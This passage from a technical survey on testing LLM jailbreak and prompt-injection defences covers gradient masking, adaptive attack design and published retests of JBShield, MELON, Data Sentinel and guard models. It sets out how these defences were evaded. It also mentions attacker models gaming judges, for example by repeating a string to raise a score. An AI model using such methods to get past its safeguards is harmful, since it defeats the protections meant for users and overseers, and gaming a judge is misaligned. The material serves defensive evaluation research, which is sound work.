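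- *MultiBreak* (2026) compared multi-turn conversations with machine-written single-turn attacks for the same harmful goals, and found that the conversations exposed more weaknesses.

An evaluator can now include this kind of attack without hiring people, though people may still find things that the automated attackers miss.

Later work has also made the size of the multi-turn advantage less certain. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks using the same judge and the same number of turns and retries for each. The ranking of the attacks changed substantially, and some lost much of their lead once they had no more search than the others. *APort Vault* found that almost all of the multi-turn advantage came from forged receipts, so it recommends reporting results by technique. It's well established that single-turn tests miss successful attacks, but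 a figure like "86% against 35%" applies only to a particular attacker with a particular budget.

### A generic optimiser, run unchanged

Testing with an optimiser such as GCG is as fixed a procedure as testing with a list of attacks if the evaluator keeps the default objective, suffix length and number of steps. This is true even though the optimiser generates new text for each model.

A fixed attack set is easy to spot in a paper, because the description of the attacks would need no changes if the paper were about another defence. Li and colleagues ran all six of their automated attacks at HarmBench's default settings, which they state openly. Against DERTA, GCG did best of the six, breaking 35.0% of the requests, while the six together broke 68.3%. An evaluator who had run only GCG would have reported about half of what untailored, off-the-shelf attacks could break.

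Default settings can be wrong for a particular target, as happened in the Purple Problem experiments, and a poor starting suffix can also make GCG fail. A paper that reports a failed run should therefore show that the search had stopped improving by the time it ended.

### A failed search taken for robustness

The best-documented version of this mistake comes from image classifiers. An attacker searching for adversarial examples usually follows the gradient of the classifier's error. Some defences leave the attacker without a useful gradient, which is called gradient masking. The search then fails, although images that would fool the classifier still exist.

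In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted to ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist attackers with white-box access, but none had a formal proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. Under each paper's own threat model, new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The remaining two, both based on training against adversarial examples, were as robust as claimed.

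A defence can hide the gradient in three ways:

- It can include a step with no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of zeros and ones, so a slight change in brightness usually changes nothing and the gradient is zero.
- It can add randomness, so that a gradient computed from one random draw points the wrong way for the next.
- It can pass the image through so many steps of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

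The attacks got around each of these. Suppose a defence first cleans an image x with a function g and then classifies the result with f, so that the whole system computes f(g(x)). If g has no useful gradient but changes the image only slightly, then g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the gradient of g as if it were 1:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

The attacker runs the real defence forwards to get its output, but skips the defence when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. For thermometer encoding, the attackers ran the real encoding forwards and used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the encoding designers' own attack, with the same limit on changes to the image.

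Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. One such defence kept 32.8% accuracy against its designers' strongest attack, but averaging the gradient reduced that to zero. The designers had considered an attack over a much larger set of random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible.

In several of these cases the designers had attacked their own defence and took the attack's failure as evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a search has failed for this reason. The right-hand column of the table adapts them to jailbreaks, which the paper didn't study.

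| Sign in a test on images | Rough counterpart in a jailbreak test |
|---|---|
| A single step does better than many steps | The starting text works better than the text after hundreds of steps |
| An attacker without gradients does better than one with them | Someone rewording prompts in a chat window does better than a gradient search |
| An attack with no limit on changes still falls short of 100% | A search that may rewrite the whole text still can't get anything past a guard that allows ordinary prompts |
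| Random sampling finds successes that the gradient search missed | Random token swaps do better than swaps chosen by gradient |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate | Longer suffixes and more steps don't raise the ASR |

These signs are less specific to gradient masking in attacks on text. GCG's gradients are rough estimates even on an undefended model, so a chat user might beat GCG even when the defence masks no gradients. An evaluator who sees one of the signs can conclude that the search was weak, but not that gradient masking caused the weakness. Either way, the low ASR is poor evidence that the defence works.

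### The case for an uninformed attacker

All of these problems make a defence look better than it is. If a defence fails a static test, that result still holds, because one working attack is enough to show a vulnerability.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy rely on this asymmetry in their August 2026 audit, *Breaking the Assumptions*. Their attacker is uninformed and doesn't adapt to the defence. They argue that a defence whose assumptions fail against off-the-shelf prompts "cannot appeal to adaptive robustness as an excuse". Carlini and Wagner gave the same reason for running the zero-knowledge test first.

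The audit tested six defences that act on the user's input, using six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters run on a local workstation. The single-turn tests used 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. These were fluent requests built on role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, unlike the gibberish that GCG tends to find. The researchers wrote down what each defence assumes about attacks and predicted how the results would look if that assumption were false. They say they fixed these predictions before inspecting the data.

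| Defence | What it assumes | Mean ASR, single-turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Random changes to a few characters break the attack | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | The attack is a block at the end, and deleting it exposes the harmful request | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masking some words and having the model fill them in removes the attack | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording the prompt removes the attack | 16.0% |
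| Perplexity filter | Attacks are improbable text | 11.5% |

If the attack isn't in a block at the end of the prompt, deleting more text shouldn't help. As predicted, the attack success rate against Erase-and-Check was the same whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Also as predicted, the perplexity detector flagged nothing at any of the five thresholds, because the prompts read like ordinary English.

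The averages are less informative than they look because the audit has one of the problems described above. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts even without a defence, so the test couldn't have shown a defence helping them. The single-turn evidence therefore comes almost entirely from Phi-4, which had an undefended ASR of 24%, and Granite 4.1, which had one of 56%. No defence came close to stopping the attacks on either model, although Self-Denoised Smoothing halved Granite's ASR to 28%.

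Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make models less safe, since the ASR rose above its undefended level in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence. The evidence for this is weaker. Five of the 11 involve Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter, which are only supposed to block prompts. A filter can't cause a jailbreak by letting a prompt through unchanged, so those rises, which reached 11 points, presumably come from chance variation between runs or mistakes by the judge. The largest rise, from 24% to 38% for Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, is only a little bigger, and its p-value of about 0.03 isn't corrected for the 30 comparisons.

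The audit refutes any general claim that these defences stop jailbreaks, but it doesn't contradict the narrower claims their designers made. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers attacks with a fragile suffix, and the perplexity filter's designers had said that it fails on prompts written by people. The results still matter to anyone who installs one of these defences expecting it to handle whatever users type.

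The sixth defence, a monitor that reads the whole conversation after each turn, was tested differently, with the attacker spreading a harmful request over four turns. Of 6,000 conversations, 42.1% ended in a jailbreak. For DeepSeek-r1, which had refused every single-turn prompt, the rate was 75.7%. The audit has no multi-turn results without the monitor, so we can't tell from these figures how much it helped. But it raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak, compared with 15.1% of those that didn't. The monitor therefore failed against an attacker who didn't know it was there, though a different rule for raising an alarm might do better. The researchers had to choose the rule themselves because the published design leaves it open.

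## Designing an attack for one particular defence

Going beyond a static test means designing an attack for the particular defence, which is easy to do badly. In 2017 almost no paper on defending image classifiers tested its defence with an adaptive attack, but by 2020 nearly all did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their designers. The new attacks used only known techniques but got round all thirteen, and most of the defences added no robustness. The designers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

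### Why one standard attack isn't enough

In many of the original tests, evaluators reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for the new one. An attack reused this way is a fixed procedure, even if it was adaptive against the earlier defence.

Two of the thirteen cases show why reusing an attack built for another defence fails. The defence k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer of the classifier and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the classifier's output jump, which masks the gradient. An attacker needs another way to search, such as one that uses only the classifier's scores, but that doesn't by itself hide an image from a detector such as The Odds are Odd. Against detectors, Tramèr and colleagues often had more success by changing the goal of the search. They altered the attack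 image until the classifier's internal representation of it resembled that of an ordinary image from another class. Changing the goal in this way doesn't restore a masked gradient, so it wouldn't solve the attacker's problem with k-Winners-Take-All.

Tramèr and colleagues sorted what had worked into six themes, and even the most widely useful one applied to only seven of the thirteen defences. They conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence. Their own attacks stayed close to ordinary gradient descent, and a standard attack is still a good first check, but it can't be the whole test. The pattern seems to have lasted. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break each new image defence, and notes that the defences that survive have serious limitations.

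### The procedure, step by step

Tramèr and colleagues described their reasoning from their first reading of a defence to the final attack, because earlier papers had mostly shown only the attack that worked. Their method applies to jailbreak defences roughly as follows.

1. Read the paper and the code, looking for reasons why the defence might still fail. The code may contain thresholds, fixed prompts and processing steps that the paper leaves out. Tramèr and colleagues were able to get the code for all thirteen defences.
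2. Write down what the defence assumes about attacks. A perplexity filter assumes that attacks are improbable text. MELON, as Nasr and colleagues point out, implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing its hidden request for a summary. Each assumption suggests an attack that would violate it.
3. Test each component alone. With the guard switched off, does the attack work on the bare model? With the model's reply ignored, how hard is it to get a harmful request past the guard? Complicated defences often depend on one or two components, and an attack aimed at those tends to be both simpler and stronger.
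4. Choose an objective that covers the model and the defence together. If the defence rewrites the input before the model reads it, the search should run through that step too. Extra terms in the objective should go in only if the attack needs them.
5. Start with the simplest attack that could work, and add to it only when it fails. Every attack that Tramèr and colleagues built was simpler than the adaptive attack in the paper it refuted. It is also easier to see why a simple attack has failed.
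6. Diagnose each failure. Record separately whether the model complied and whether each component raised an alarm, since "0% success" could mean either that the model refused or that the guard caught everything. If the objective looks right, try another search method or more steps before blaming the objective.
7. Stop by a rule set beforehand, such as a number of search steps per request and a number of redesigns. Tune the attack on a small pilot set and report the results on other requests.

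The fourth step causes the least obvious mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues found that many tests used an objective that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect search would have failed. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score is above 0.5, a guard flags any text scoring above 0.5, and the attacker searches for the text with the lowest total. Text A scores 0 for refusal and 0.6 with the guard, for a total of 0.6. Text B scores 0.4 on both, for a total of 0.8. The search selects A, which the guard flags, although B gets past both. The evaluator could fix this by counting only how far each score exceeds its threshold. A would then total 0.1 and B would total 0, so the search would select B.

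The stopping rule in the last step guards against a defence designer who wants the attack to fail and stops at the first disappointing run, and against an outsider who wants it to succeed, tries dozens of settings on the same requests and reports the best result.

### A perplexity filter in 2023

Researchers applied this kind of reasoning to jailbreaks soon after GCG appeared. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested several simple defences, including a perplexity filter, on open models of about 7 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a prompt of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ, its logarithm is

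−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

the average over all tokens of how surprising each one is after the tokens before it. The filter rejects a prompt if this exceeds a threshold. A windowed version scores the prompt in chunks of ten tokens and rejects it if any chunk scores too high, which makes it harder to hide a little gibberish in a lot of ordinary text. The team set each threshold just high enough to let through every harmful prompt in a standard collection when no attack was attached.

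At most 1% of the prompts attacked with unmodified GCG passed the plain filter on any of the five models, and none passed the windowed filter.

An attacker who knows about the filter will search for a suffix that is also probable text. The team therefore changed the quantity that GCG minimises to

(1 − α) L_target + α L_ppl.

L_target is GCG's usual objective with the sign reversed, so it is low when the model is likely to give the chosen reply. L_ppl is low when the suffix reads like ordinary text. The weight α sets how much the attacker prioritises getting past the filter.

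GCG couldn't reliably pass the windowed filter and still jailbreak the model. With α at 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the plain filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and at higher weights the suffixes stopped working as jailbreaks. A simpler change, cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10, raised the average ASR from 32% to 52% and the share passing the ten-token windows from 17% to 32%. The team concluded that the filter held up even against an attacker with white-box access, though only "with currently available optimizers". They also thought it too strict to use alone, because the windowed filter rejected about one in eleven ordinary requests.

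The same optimiser did better against another defence in the paper, in which a second LLM paraphrases each prompt before the model sees it. Paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate on the Vicuna model from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack. An informed attacker can first find a string that breaks the model, then find an input that makes the paraphraser output that string. The team showed that the second step was possible with one ten-token example, which proves that the defence has a weakness but gives no success rate.

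Later work produced a different result for the filter. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reports an adaptive attack that got past a windowed perplexity filter on Llama-2-7B, a model with strong safety training. The attack used random search and discarded every candidate that the filter would reject. This made the filter a hard limit on the search, so there was no need to choose a weight α. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the later filter's threshold was much more lenient, letting through 99.9% of ordinary prompts. Still, the 2023 result seems to have reflected GCG's weakness at least as much as the filter's strength. Jain and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that text optimisers might or might not improve quickly.

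An evaluator who had started from the filter's assumption might not have needed an optimiser, because people were already writing jailbreaks in fluent English, like those that passed the filter in Pratap and colleagues' audit.

### JBShield and the attack built for it

The retest of JBShield follows most of the procedure and shows the intermediate failures. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, start from the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in its hidden states. They compare harmful prompts with harmless ones to find a "toxic" direction, and jailbreak prompts with plain harmful ones to find a "jailbreak" direction. For each new prompt, the detector computes how closely the prompt's hidden states line up with each direction, giving scores s_t and s_j. It flags the prompt only if

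s_t ≥ T_t and s_j ≥ T_j,

where T_t and T_j are thresholds set from about 90 example prompts. The "and" is there because a plain harmful request should raise only the toxic score, and the model can be left to refuse it. When the detector flags a prompt, a second component adjusts the hidden states to strengthen the toxic signal and weaken the jailbreak signal, which pushes the model back towards refusing.

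JBShield cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2% across nine attacks and five open models. Its designers also used 50 prompts per model to test it against three adaptive attacks, whose objectives included weakening the toxic signal and strengthening the jailbreak signal. All three had a 0% success rate on Llama-3-8B.

*Revisiting JBShield*, by Derya and Sunar, retested the defence on that model in 2026. Their attacker had perfect knowledge, including the model's weights and JBShield's directions, example data and thresholds. The attacker could only add a suffix to the prompt, and had 600 search steps for each of 100 harmful requests. An attack succeeded if an automatic judge rated the reply unsafe and the detector didn't flag the prompt.

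Standard GCG found no suffix that evaded the detector. Derya and Sunar then tried three kinds of objective. The first weakened the model's tendency to refuse, using another direction in the hidden states that earlier research had linked to refusal. The second lowered the detector's scores, and the third did both. The table gives their main results. They calculated the ASR only over requests for which the search had produced a candidate suffix, so the last column converts it to successes out of all 100 requests.

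| What the search tried to do | Requests with a candidate suffix | Reported ASR | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken refusal | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Lower the jailbreak score | 100 | 0.0% | 0 |
| Lower both scores, equally weighted | 98 | 14.2% | 14 |
| Lower the toxic score | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Weaken refusal and lower the toxic score | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

Prompts that weakened refusal usually worked on the model, but the detector caught nearly all of them. Lowering the jailbreak score was easy, but the prompts that evaded the detector this way got no harmful replies. The toxic score was the better target. The detector flagged a prompt only when both scores were above their thresholds, so a prompt passed once its toxic score fell below the threshold, even though its jailbreak score stayed above its own threshold every time.

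The third row illustrates Tramèr and colleagues' warning about extra terms. An attacker needs to lower only one of the two scores. Trying to lower both cut the number of successes from 47 to 14, because changes that lowered one score tended to raise the other. An evaluator who had tried only the version that weighted both scores equally might have concluded that JBShield was fairly robust.

Derya and Sunar present the combined attack as the strongest because its reported success rate was 53.4%, against 50.0% for the other attack. The 53.4% leaves out 12 requests for which the combined attack produced no candidate, but those are failures for the attacker too. Counted over all 100 requests, the two attacks tie. With JBShield's second component also switched on, the combined attack's reported rate was 30.7%, or 27 of the 100 requests.

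The attack success rate was 0% in the designers' adaptive tests and nearly 50% in Derya and Sunar's, though the gap is approximate because the two tests used different requests. The attack also worked when Derya and Sunar rebuilt the detector with between 10 and 50 examples of each kind of prompt and ran the search again, with reported success rates from 43.6% to 64.1%. This suggests a flaw in the detection rule rather than an unlucky choice of examples. Zhang and colleagues based the detector on their observation that jailbreak prompts still activate the toxic concept. This was true of the nine attacks they studied, none of which was designed to hide that activation.

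### The rebuilt defence

Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the hidden states align with the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. Ordinary harmless prompts produce one typical pattern and plain harmful prompts another. RTV flags prompts whose pattern is far from both, using a distance that accounts for how much the 15 numbers normally vary and how they correlate. It needs no examples of jailbreaks, and Derya and Sunar set the threshold to flag about 5% of prompts that contain no attack.

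RTV caught all 164 of the test prompts made to beat JBShield. This is weak evidence of RTV's robustness, because the attacker who made those prompts knew nothing about RTV. Derya and Sunar therefore gave an attacker perfect knowledge of RTV, including its threshold, and designed two new objectives to imitate the harmless pattern while weakening refusal. The better one succeeded on 7% of requests and used 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They think the two aims conflict because weakening refusal pushes the hidden states away from the harmless pattern.

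The 7% seems provisional because the defence's designers also designed the attack, and they tested only one model. The searches used 515 of the 600 permitted steps on average, so most ran out of steps before finding anything. However, the searches that succeeded usually did so early, which suggests that more steps of the same kind would add little, though a different kind of attack might add more.

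The black-box attack PAIR may already beat RTV more often than the fully informed attack does. RTV detected 58% of 50 PAIR prompts, while JBShield scored 77%. PAIR's prompts are fluent, and the detector's readings for them are close to those for harmless prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded on 30% of prompts against undefended Llama-3-8B. If RTV missed 42% of those successes, the attack success rate would be about 13%, nearly double that of the fully informed attack. This estimate is rough because the prompts that work on the model may be easier or harder to detect than the rest. But an informed attacker can also use PAIR, so evaluations of RTV's robustness should test PAIR and count its successes.

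### Designers who attack their own defences

Designers who test their own defences have little incentive to find a strong attack, which could waste months of their work and probably prevent the paper from being published. A weak attack makes their results look good. This can influence even honest designers. Someone who believes in a defence will naturally stop when an attack fails, and keep debugging when one works suspiciously well.

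Tramèr and colleagues also offer a kinder explanation. Papers that broke defences rarely described how their writers found the attack or which other ideas had failed, so designers couldn't learn the method from them. Both explanations fit the evidence from the thirteen defences but need different remedies. Better guidance should help designers who don't know how to build an attack, but only an outside tester can fix the incentive.

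JBShield's own adaptive test also shows that such work can be hard to check afterwards. According to Derya and Sunar, the JBShield paper doesn't describe its attack objective in detail and no implementation was publicly available, so nobody can say exactly why the attack failed on Llama-3-8B. The paper's summary gives an average ASR of 0.4% for the attack based on AutoDAN, a method that evolves readable prompts, but the results for the five models average 3.6%, because the attack succeeded 18% of the time on one of them.

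A designer can make an in-house test more convincing by publishing the attack's code, its objective and the attempts that failed. They can also run the attack against a deliberately weakened copy of the defence, such as one with a component removed. If the attack can't break even the weakened copy, its failure against the full version isn't informative.

Outsiders also have an incentive to show that a defence fails. A paper that breaks a published defence is easier to publish than one that doesn't, and Derya and Sunar were proposing a replacement. Nothing suggests that this distorted their main finding, but it is a good reason to check denominators, such as the 88 used to calculate their 53.4%.

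### Coding assistants as test attackers

Outside experts are expensive, and few defences are ever tested by one. A coding assistant, an LLM that can read and run code, might do some of the same work cheaply. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a paper from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, tried this on three defences against prompt injection: DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT. Assistants such as Claude Code read each defence's code, identified its hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks in ordinary language to exploit them. This covers the first two steps of the procedure and part of the fourth.

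According to the abstract, the assistants' attacks raised attack success rates "by up to 50–60%". The abstract doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. From a starting rate of 20%, a rise of 60 percentage points gives 80%, while a relative rise of 60% gives 32%. "Up to" also means that the figure is for the best case. We can safely conclude that the assistants found weaknesses in prompt injection defences that earlier tests had missed. The study didn't test jailbreak defences.

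The result is hard to reconcile with Tramèr and colleagues' claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests that claim most directly, by asking LLM agents to break image-classifier defences on their own. The best agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. An agent using a stronger LLM broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Coding models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so those rates are probably out of date, but the gap between exercises and real code may remain relevant for longer. An evaluator shouldn't assume that an agent which does well on exercises can handle a research group's repository.

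Systems from 2026 automate more of the cycle of trying, diagnosing and revising. In *AutoRISE* (2026), which concerns jailbreaks, a coding agent rewrites the program that generates the attacks. A fixed test then runs the program against the target models for a set time, three judges score the replies, and the system uses the score to decide whether to keep the edit. The agent also sees which techniques worked on which models and the reasons for the judges' decisions, which it can use to diagnose failures. *Claudini* (2026) uses automated research to discover new attack algorithms for LLMs. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) looks for vulnerabilities in deployed AI agents and stores explanations of why attacks work, in a form that later evidence can refute. These explanations resemble the hypotheses that Tramèr and colleagues wrote down by hand about each defence.

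An evaluator could give such a system the defence's code, a fixed budget and a pilot set of requests, then run its best attacks on requests the system has never seen. Somebody should also read a sample of the successes, because an agent that keeps every edit that raises its score will also keep edits that only make the judge count a failed attack as a success.

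## Published defences retested with adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, whereas the JBShield retest covered one. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, was released in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security in 2026. The fourteen researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Later papers on adaptive attacks routinely cite this result, often wrongly implying that it covers jailbreaks and prompt injection equally.

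### One loop, run in four ways

All the attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, selects the promising ones, and updates whatever produces the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

They ran the gradient-based attack GCG in its standard form, with white-box access, against only one defence, RPO, which adds a protective string to the prompt.

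**Reinforcement learning.** In each session, an attacker LLM with no safety training wrote a candidate attack and revised it over five rounds, using the defended system's output and a score as feedback. The attacker ran 32 sessions per task, and each session's score was that of its best attempt. Training then adjusted the attacker's weights to make the choices from the higher-scoring sessions more likely. The attacker also received the methods section of each defence's paper, so it was informed about the published design.

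The search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts, eight at a time, from a pool deliberately kept varied in length and style. A second LLM commented on each attempt and graded it from 1 to 10, because a pass/fail result would not show which failed attempts came closest to succeeding. The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario. When the defence was a guard model, the search also received the guard's score and whether it had raised an alarm.

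More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They entered prompt injections, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and tried again. The organisers hid the models' names and didn't tell participants that a defence might be present, so the participants were uninformed attackers with very good feedback.

The search and the competition both used AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. In AgentDojo an agent with tools such as email and a calendar works on a user's task, and one of the items it reads contains an injection. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's action. The search ran on 80 scenarios.

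### Results for the twelve defences

For defences tested on AgentDojo, the agent is Gemini 2.5 Pro except where the table names another model. Unless the table names another test, their "earlier" figure is the ASR that Nasr and colleagues measured with the benchmark's standard fixed injection. That injection doesn't apply to RPO or StruQ.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Problem tested | Earlier ASR | ASR in the retest |
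|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | 28% | 99% |
| Defensive prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | 21% | 95% |
| Defensive prompt | RPO | Jailbreaks | – | 96–98% |
| Training against attacks | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 5.4% (best automated attack in Li and colleagues' test) | 100% |
| Training against attacks | StruQ | Prompt injection | – | Every case tested |
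| Training against attacks | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 2% (previously reported) | 96% |
| Guard model | Protect AI Detector | Prompt injection | 15% | 90% |
| Guard model | PromptGuard | Prompt injection | 26% | 94% |
| Guard model | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 0% | 71% |
| Guard model | Model Armor | Prompt injection | 28% | 90% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Near zero (designers' test) | Over 80% |
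| Hidden check | MELON | Prompt injection | 0% | 89% (95% with Llama-3.3-70B) |

Hidden checks rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and flags the text if the model doesn't repeat the key. The attack that evaded it redefined the user's task in terms of the attacker's, so the model still repeated the key. The "over 80%" figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the tasks in that test, so it isn't directly comparable with the other figures. Accuracy was about the same without a defence.

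The table leaves out the undefended results. With no defence, the fixed injection succeeded in 30% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spotlighting and Model Armor lowered that to 28% and PromptGuard to 26%, so these three barely helped even against a fixed attack. A static test with an undefended control would have raised doubts about them. PIGuard and MELON are better examples of a defence that looks perfect in a static test and then fails against adaptive attacks, since both stopped the fixed injection completely.

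The search succeeded in every scenario against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard reduced this to 71% of scenarios, but it also lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

Results on GPT-5 Mini were less one-sided. The fixed injection never worked on that model, even with no defence, so every defence would have scored perfectly on a static test without contributing anything. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these success rates. That seems likely, but they didn't test it, and for now PIGuard and Spotlighting appear to have helped on this model.

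### What this means for jailbreak defences

The paper reports jailbreak tests for only two of its twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, using harmful requests from HarmBench. The four guard models were tested only against prompt injections, although their designers had trained them on known jailbreaks or injections. Nobody in the competition attacked a jailbreak defence. None of the twelve defences is a layered system like those that protect commercial chatbots from misuse. On jailbreaks, the paper therefore shows only that one defensive prompt and one trained defence failed against a strong adaptive attacker.

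The two jailbreak figures also depend on a less reliable judge. AgentDojo uses code to check whether the agent took the forbidden action, whereas in a jailbreak test someone or something has to decide whether a reply is harmful. The attacker used against RPO and Circuit Breakers was trained on a score that included the output of HarmBench's own classifier. An attacker trained this way can learn to elicit replies that the classifier labels harmful but that wouldn't help a criminal. Nasr and colleagues warn about this, and they saw something similar with StruQ, where the attacker LLM raised its score just by repeating a string many times. The 100% against Circuit Breakers may therefore include some replies that would be useless to a criminal.

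The classifier is unlikely to explain the whole result. In Li and colleagues' study, where people checked the replies, human red teamers had already broken Circuit Breakers on 51.7% of requests. The fitted attack in *Revisiting JBShield* succeeded against a third jailbreak defence on nearly half of requests. The developer of a new jailbreak defence should expect an adaptive attacker to do much better than a static test suggests, but not necessarily to succeed on more than 90% of requests.

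### Knowledge, feedback, computation and skill

The new attackers had more knowledge, better feedback, more computation and more skill than those in most of the original tests, so the difference between 0% and 90% doesn't show how much each contributed.

The MELON comparison comes closest to separating the effect of knowing the defence from the effect of feedback and repeated attempts. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the fixed injection succeeded in 23% of scenarios, the search without explicit knowledge of the defence in 76%, and the search with the paper and code in 95%. Most of the rise came with feedback and repeated attempts. Having the paper and code added 19 points, or about 15 of the 80 scenarios.

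The 19-point gain is a rough estimate, since Nasr and colleagues say the search varies a lot from run to run. The informed search did better because it quickly began writing injections that behaved differently when MELON reran the model with a request for a summary, while the uninformed search found such injections only by luck.

Computation seems to have mattered less for the search than the paper's emphasis on well-resourced attackers suggests. Against the seven add-on defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 14 to 46, counting only scenarios that the search eventually broke. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which a determined person could type in a few days. Training an attacker LLM by reinforcement learning takes far more computation.

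*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) isolates skill and feedback more cleanly. The team built 100 new prompt injection scenarios in which the injected instruction asks for a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. Sixteen LLM agents work on each scenario with at most 320 queries in total, sharing notes and copying from each other's best attempts. The researchers changed the model behind these agents and kept the rest of the attack the same. The table gives ASRs after 150 queries, converted from the paper's resistance rates.

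| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Both weaker attackers had an ASR of zero against Gemini 4 Argon, but the strongest attacker reached 34% when it used all 320 queries. Claims that a model resists automated attack therefore go out of date as attackers get better models, even if the defence stays the same.

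Two other comparisons varied what the attacker could see and remember. When Kurakin and colleagues let a Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker read the target's private reasoning, its attack success rate rose from 27% to 39% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0% to 8% against Gemini 4 Argon. Memory made a larger difference. A Gemini 4 Argon attacker that began with no stored strategies beat Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios when it started each one afresh, and in 95% when it could store what had worked and use it in later scenarios. A test that resets the attacker for every request can miss this kind of learning.

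### What the human competition shows

The search and the human participants attacked the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of defence, model and task. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and in every scenario at least one participant succeeded.

A group has a large advantage when one success is enough. If each of n people independently has a probability p of breaking a scenario, the probability that at least one of them does is

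1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 300 people each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. The real participants weren't independent or equally skilled, but the calculation shows how a group can succeed almost every time even when most of its members fail. By contrast, the search ran once per scenario, with no restarts.

Individual participants' results were much closer to the search's. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. The competition therefore doesn't show that a typical skilled person beats an automated attacker.

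It shows that a working attack existed in every scenario, which is what V(T), the true vulnerability, measures. This is often the relevant fact for a public chatbot, because jailbreaks are easy to copy. Individual results are more useful to a company that wants to know how long a single attacker would need.

The competition also shows that an attacker doesn't need to know a defence's design to beat it. People who hadn't been told about a defence beat every challenge, including those protected by MELON, which depends on a secret. However, they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which most attackers outside a competition can't do.

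On one of the competition's PromptGuard challenges, 9.3% of submissions to Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without the guard and 23.8% succeeded with it. The higher rate with the guard probably doesn't mean that PromptGuard made the model less safe. The prizes went to the shortest working injections, so people who had found one kept submitting shorter versions, and the share of successful submissions depends on how long they continued.

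### A separate attack for each of eight defences

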